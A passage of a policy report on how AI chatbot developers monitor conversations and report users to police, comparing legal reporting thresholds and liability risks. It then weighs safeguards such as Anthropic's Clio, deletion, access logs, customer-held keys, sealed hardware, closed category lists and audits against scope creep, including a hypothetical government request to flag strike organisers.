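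Their proposal would open the threshold to outside scrutiny but wouldn't necessarily lower the threshold. A regulator could tell a company that it reports too many people or too few. But after an attack, the regulator would face the same public anger that OpenAI did, and might respond by demanding more reports.

### How the thresholds compare

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, imposes a narrower duty. It took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure to prevent suicidal content and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also tell the state each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

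SB 243 widens what an operator must look for, since an operator cannot respond to suicidal thoughts that it does not detect. But the law keeps the response within the conversation. SB 53, another California law in force since January, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell an authority within 24 hours about a critical safety incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Those incidents concern catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control, so a user's threat to shoot someone would not normally count.

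| Rule | What triggers it | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" | May disclose contents to a government body |
| US child abuse reporting law | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Must report to NCMEC |
| California's rule for psychotherapists | "A serious threat of physical violence" against an identifiable victim | Therapists must try to protect the victim |
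| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Hosting services must tell the authorities |
| California's SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts | Must refer the user to crisis services |
| OpenAI's April 2026 notice | "An imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Says it notifies the police |

A legislature that turned OpenAI's notice into law would make the company's promise enforceable, but would also have to define "imminent" and "credible". One that copied Article 18 would require companies to act on suspicion. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose the opposite approach for the United States. They would require a warrant whenever the government compels a company to disclose contents, and clarify that key exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it.

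### What a company risks for an unneeded report

An American company faces little legal risk if it reports a harmless user in good faith. *§ 8.03 Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains that people can sue a provider that unlawfully discloses their communications, but that the provider has defences. The Act's emergency exception also allows for honest mistakes. If the Act does not cover chatbots, users cannot sue under it. A defamation claim is also difficult in California, which protects reports to the police unless the person making them knows they are false or recklessly disregards the truth. For reports of child abuse material, federal law gives providers broad immunity.

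The minimum award for a successful claim under the Stored Communications Act is $1,000. If OpenAI made 800 referrals a year, all unlawful, and every user sued and won that minimum, it would pay $800,000, before legal fees and any larger awards. A single wrongful-death verdict could cost more. Many users would never sue, because they would not know the company had reported them or could not prove what it had disclosed.

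Financial reporting shows how companies respond to such incentives. American financial institutions can face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the reports they make. They filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Police cannot follow up millions of reports about violence in the same way, and a police visit to someone's home harms that person far more than an unread report about a bank transfer does.

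The lawsuits could also lead companies to monitor users less. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI's staff saw the danger and recommended action. If courts made liability depend on such knowledge, a developer could protect itself by reviewing fewer accounts or discouraging employees from writing down their concerns. Claims of unsafe design instead encourage monitoring, because a company that fails to look for known dangers may seem careless. A developer that faces both kinds of claim is safest if it monitors widely and reports readily.

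A developer whose excessive reporting seriously breaches the GDPR's principles can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator would have to show that the developer had no lawful reason to report, and the GDPR expressly accepts individual reports of possible crimes. A large fine is more plausible for a developer that searched everyone's conversations for an undisclosed purpose than for one that called the police about the wrong person.

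## Which safeguards can hold the scope in place?

The law lets developers widen much of their own monitoring, so the limits on that monitoring often depend on how they build and run it. Technical safeguards can stop staff from reading conversations or the developer from storing them. Organisational safeguards, such as expiry dates and outside audits, can make wider monitoring harder to start or easier to end. Few of the safeguards now in use restrict what the classifiers look for.

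### Showing staff only grouped summaries

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as its language and topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations on similar topics.
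3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A final check by a model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.
6. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to explore.

An analyst might learn that thousands of people asked for help with a CV, but not who they were. If a topic had to come from at least 50 accounts to be shown (an invented figure), one that only 12 people raised would not appear.

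To test these protections, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations at different stages. It found information that could identify a person or a specific group in about 10 percent of the original conversations, 1.5 percent of the individual summaries and none of the group summaries. In a separate check, the same method rated 98 percent of 1,237 examples correctly.

Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only grouped results, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from those results. They identified no one but linked one group in the results to a popular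 open source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). But in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz found that layers of protection like Clio's can fail together, and contrasted these with systems such as Urania that offer a formal privacy guarantee.

Clio's privacy protections limit who sees users' data in research, but they hardly limit monitoring for misuse. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* confirms that the version used for safety work is separate.

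Anthropic has a practical reason for the difference, since it cannot ban an anonymous group. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

When the research version finds violations, Anthropic routinely passes the grouped results to the safety team. These results do not name anyone, but staff could use them to decide where to search next.

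Clio can also help narrow the monitoring. Anthropic used it to find that its classifiers were wrongly flagging CVs, ordinary programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic can use such findings to correct the classifiers, which spares innocent users from having staff read their chats.

### Deletion, access logs and customer-held keys

Automatic deletion limits how far back a developer can search. It has an advantage over most other safeguards because a developer that lengthens the storage period cannot recover conversations it has already erased. But the developer can still search new messages. Anthropic, for example, runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic, even for customers with zero data retention.

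For covered models, Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a stored conversation, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. This should deter employees from reading customers' conversations out of curiosity. It would not prevent scope creep, because if Anthropic approved new reasons for reading conversations, the log would record those readings as authorised.

A log is also of little use to outsiders who cannot see it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations optional "access transparency audit logs". Its current text no longer mentions the technical white paper it referred customers to in July.

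Customer-held encryption keys are a stronger limit. If only the customer has the key, the developer's staff cannot read the stored copy of a conversation. The model still has to process the unencrypted text to answer it, so the developer's classifiers can still scan new messages.

Anthropic offers this protection through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system of customer-controlled storage. The payments company Stripe, for example, plans to keep its logs in its own Amazon cloud environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer has to turn on each one it wants.

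OpenAI is developing a version in which it stores the encrypted text but its staff have no copy of the customer's key. It already lets some business customers control their encryption keys in other products, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

These arrangements limit what data the developer holds and who can read it, but they don't let customers control what the developer monitors for. Anthropic says its systems look for "signals of serious misuse", including cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen logins, but the word "including" means the list may not be complete.

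However, customers would have a good chance of noticing an addition because they receive the flags. If a bank's security team began receiving alerts about employees' political opinions, it could ask Anthropic why.

A key held by the customer protects the customer rather than the person typing. If a firm holds the key, its employees may be safer from Anthropic's reviewers, but they have no protection from the firm's own reviewers.

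### Sealed hardware

A chatbot company can also run its model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the operator is not supposed to be able to read. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes how this works. The user's device and the sealed environment agree on a temporary key. The environment then proves it is running on genuine hardware in the secure mode, a step called attestation. The device encrypts each message so that only the sealed environment can decrypt it.

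Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the Signal messenger, uses this method. Its software is open source, and users can verify cryptographically that the service is running the published version (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*). Heise's *Confer* says it is unclear which AI model the service uses.

A much larger example is Incognito Chat, which Meta introduced on 13 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). It lets people talk to Meta's assistant in a sealed environment that Meta says it cannot read. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta keeps no record of the conversation on its servers. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can tell that someone opened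 Incognito Chat but not what they wrote.

Meta therefore has to deal with misuse within the conversation. According to Good Morning America, WhatsApp's head told reporters that the assistant tries to steer the user towards helpful information, then refuses to answer, and may eventually stop responding. Users cannot upload or generate images.

This design prevents much of the monitoring that other developers rely on. Meta has no stored conversations, so it cannot connect a question about a building with threats made a week earlier. Its staff cannot check whether an alarming message is part of a novel, and they have no text to send to the police. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a service, nobody at the company could have argued for a referral to the police.

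A developer could still monitor conversations inside sealed hardware by running a classifier there that sends out only alerts. Whether this keeps the scope fixed depends on what software is running. Outsiders can find out whether the developer has added a category if the code is public and users' devices check that it is the code running. If the code is secret, attestation may prove only that the program has not changed.

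Someone still has to check the proofs. The website *Is private inference real yet?* retests those from several sealed services every day, but it cannot automatically check whether a service has backdoors or is open about its upgrades. It credits one provider, near-ai, for recording software changes on a public blockchain. A developer that keeps such a record could still widen its monitoring, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed.

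The hardware has limits too. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 chips excludes sophisticated physical attacks, so someone with access to the machines might get around the seal. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) also warned that questions remained about how to verify Meta's claims.

The operator can also withdraw the service. On 8 May 2026, five days before it launched Incognito Chat, Meta ended support for end-to-end encrypted chats on Instagram, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s confusing new approach to chat privacy* (2026). Users could at least learn of that change, but few would notice a new classifier on an ordinary server.

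Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because the company cannot read the disputed conversation unless the user shares it.

### Closed lists, expiry dates and audits

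A closed list of categories would directly limit monitoring to the kinds of content it names. The EU's temporary exemption has this kind of limit, since companies may use it only against child sexual abuse. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* instead describe a usage policy that the company regularly updates as it learns how people use its models. OpenAI also revises its policy.

The table shows how far AI developers have adopted this and other organisational safeguards.

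| Safeguard | Part of the scope it limits | Adopted so far |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of categories | Content sought | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI |
| Published referral criteria | Threshold for telling the police | OpenAI in part, in *Our commitment to community safety* |
| Separation from other business uses | Who receives the data and why | Anthropic, in its terms for covered models |
| Expiry date | Any part | Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, for its usage policy |
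| Notice to users | None directly, but it reveals some disclosures | OpenAI, in its rules on government requests |
| Appeals | Threshold for bans | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Outside audit | Whatever the auditors examine | Anthropic, for results shared with researchers |

A closed list will miss some kinds of misuse because nobody can foresee them all. The terrorism database's original rules, for example, did not cover the Christchurch video. A developer could add urgent categories that expire after 90 days unless it publishes a reason to keep them.

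An expiry date does little if the people who wrote a rule can renew it without explanation. The EU's exemption lapsed because renewal needed the agreement of several institutions. A company could create a weaker version of this check by requiring an outside panel to approve each renewal, or at least to publish any objections.

A developer could also tell people, some months later, that a reviewer had read their chat and dismissed the flag. The delay would reduce the risk of warning somebody who was planning a crime. If the developer widened its monitoring, many people would start receiving these notices at once, which would reveal the change.

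Audits are useful only if they cover the part of the system that might expand. The team at Imperial College checked results that Anthropic had prepared for release against a list of privacy risks that Anthropic had written. Anthropic left its internal use of the tool and its general handling of user data off that list. The audit is good evidence that the published results did not expose anyone, but it does not show whether the safety team was searching for more than before.

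Auditors could test for scope creep by comparing the categories a company's classifiers use with those it has published. They would need the classifiers' written policies, the access logs and the number of flags in each category, which developers do not publish.

Large customers have come closest to this kind of oversight. Eight members of a security group for major American banks worked with Anthropic on who holds the data, what automated review can access and when a person may look at it, but people with free accounts have nobody to negotiate for them.

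### Who has to agree before a safeguard goes

A developer can weaken many of these safeguards on its own. Anthropic can lower Clio's minimum group sizes, lengthen its storage periods or end its outside audits, and OpenAI can rewrite its referral criteria. Both companies can change what their classifiers look for. Anthropic loosened its promises about covered models within weeks of making them.

Publishing a safeguard still helps. A company that breaks a public promise may face complaints, lawsuits or regulatory action, so it has a reason to edit the promise before changing its practice. Critics can then compare the two versions, as long as somebody has saved the old one.

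When a customer holds the encryption keys, Anthropic needs the customer's consent to read the stored records. If a bank keeps the only key, Anthropic cannot gain access by changing the policy on its website. Anthropic could refuse to offer its next model on the same terms, but the bank could then switch to another provider. A dissatisfied user of a personal account can also leave, but losing one such user would have little effect on Anthropic.

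A few limits depend on courts, regulators or legislatures. A developer cannot exempt itself from Europe's rule that companies must collect personal data for specified purposes, or from American limits on disclosure where they apply. But the same authorities can also require developers to store more data, as a court did in the New York Times case.

Sealed hardware falls between these groups. The operator can install new software without anyone's permission, but if users' devices connect only to published versions, it must publish the change or lose those connections. This safeguard works best where the code is open and independent experts read it.

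### If a government asked for a new category

Suppose a government asks a developer to flag people who discuss organising a strike at the country's ports, and to send it their names. The strike would be legal, but the government dislikes it. The table shows what each safeguard could do if the developer had adopted it.

| Safeguard | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of categories | Slows and reveals the search | The developer would have to amend a public list or break its promise |
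| Grouped summaries | Stop the release of names, if applied | They give numbers and topics, not accounts |
| Automatic deletion | Stops the search of older chats | The developer can still search new ones |
| Access log | May reveal the search later | It records which chats staff opened |
| Customer-held storage and keys | Slow and may reveal the search | The customer holds the records and sees the flags |
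| Sealed hardware with public code | Slows and may reveal the search | The developer would have to publish new software |
| Published referral criteria | Slow the search | The request plainly falls outside them |
| Separation from other business uses | Has little effect | The developer could call the search a safety measure |
| Expiry date | May end the search | Somebody has to justify renewing it |
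| Notice to users | Reveals the search | Users learn of it, unless the law requires secrecy |
| Appeals | Have no effect | Flagged users keep their accounts |
| Outside audit | May reveal the search later | Auditors could find the unpublished category |

Technical limits would do little to stop the scope of monitoring from widening. In the months before the 2024 American elections, Tamkin and colleagues used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, then grouped them with Clio. Staff looked for harmful uses and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's policy then prohibited. Anthropic did this as part of its own safety work, not at a government's request, but a developer can use the same method to find conversations about other subjects, such as strikes.

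It would also be cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so running it on 10 million would have cost about $4,900 at 2024 prices.

The effect of deletion would depend on the product. If the request arrived on 1 March 2027, a developer that kept ordinary API text for 30 days could search back only to 30 January. In a personal account, it might find a years-old chat about a strike, unless the user had deleted it.

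Customer-held storage would protect business customers better, though not completely. If OpenAI added "strike organising" to the types of problem its planned system reports, the government could learn from that label alone which customer to investigate. The customer would see the alert too, and could object.

The government might then have to approach both the developer, which runs the detection, and the customer, which holds the text. China's scheme for tracing AI agents similarly divides information between two government agencies. He et al. argue that this division leaves a record when a state compels both agencies, but acknowledge that it cannot stop the state from doing so. A private customer is more independent of the government than a second agency, though a court order could still bind it.

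A developer using sealed hardware would have to install new software to report discussions of strikes. Confer's code is public, so experts might notice such a change there. A government could avoid that risk of detection by pressing the company to close the sealed service, leaving people with one the company can read. It could also ask Meta who had opened Incognito Chat, though this would not show whether they had discussed a strike.

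The developer could refuse, as Apple promised to do when critics raised the same danger. Refusing is easier when the request has no legal force, and easier still when the developer can show that complying would mean breaking a published commitment or rebuilding its system. If the government obtained a binding order, the developer would have to challenge it in court or comply.

The strongest protection might be a court ruling that the search was unlawful, on constitutional grounds in the United States or under data protection law in Europe. But if the developer complied quietly, the union members would not know that it had flagged them, and might never have the evidence to sue. Whether a court ever gets the chance to stop the search could therefore depend on safeguards that only reveal it.
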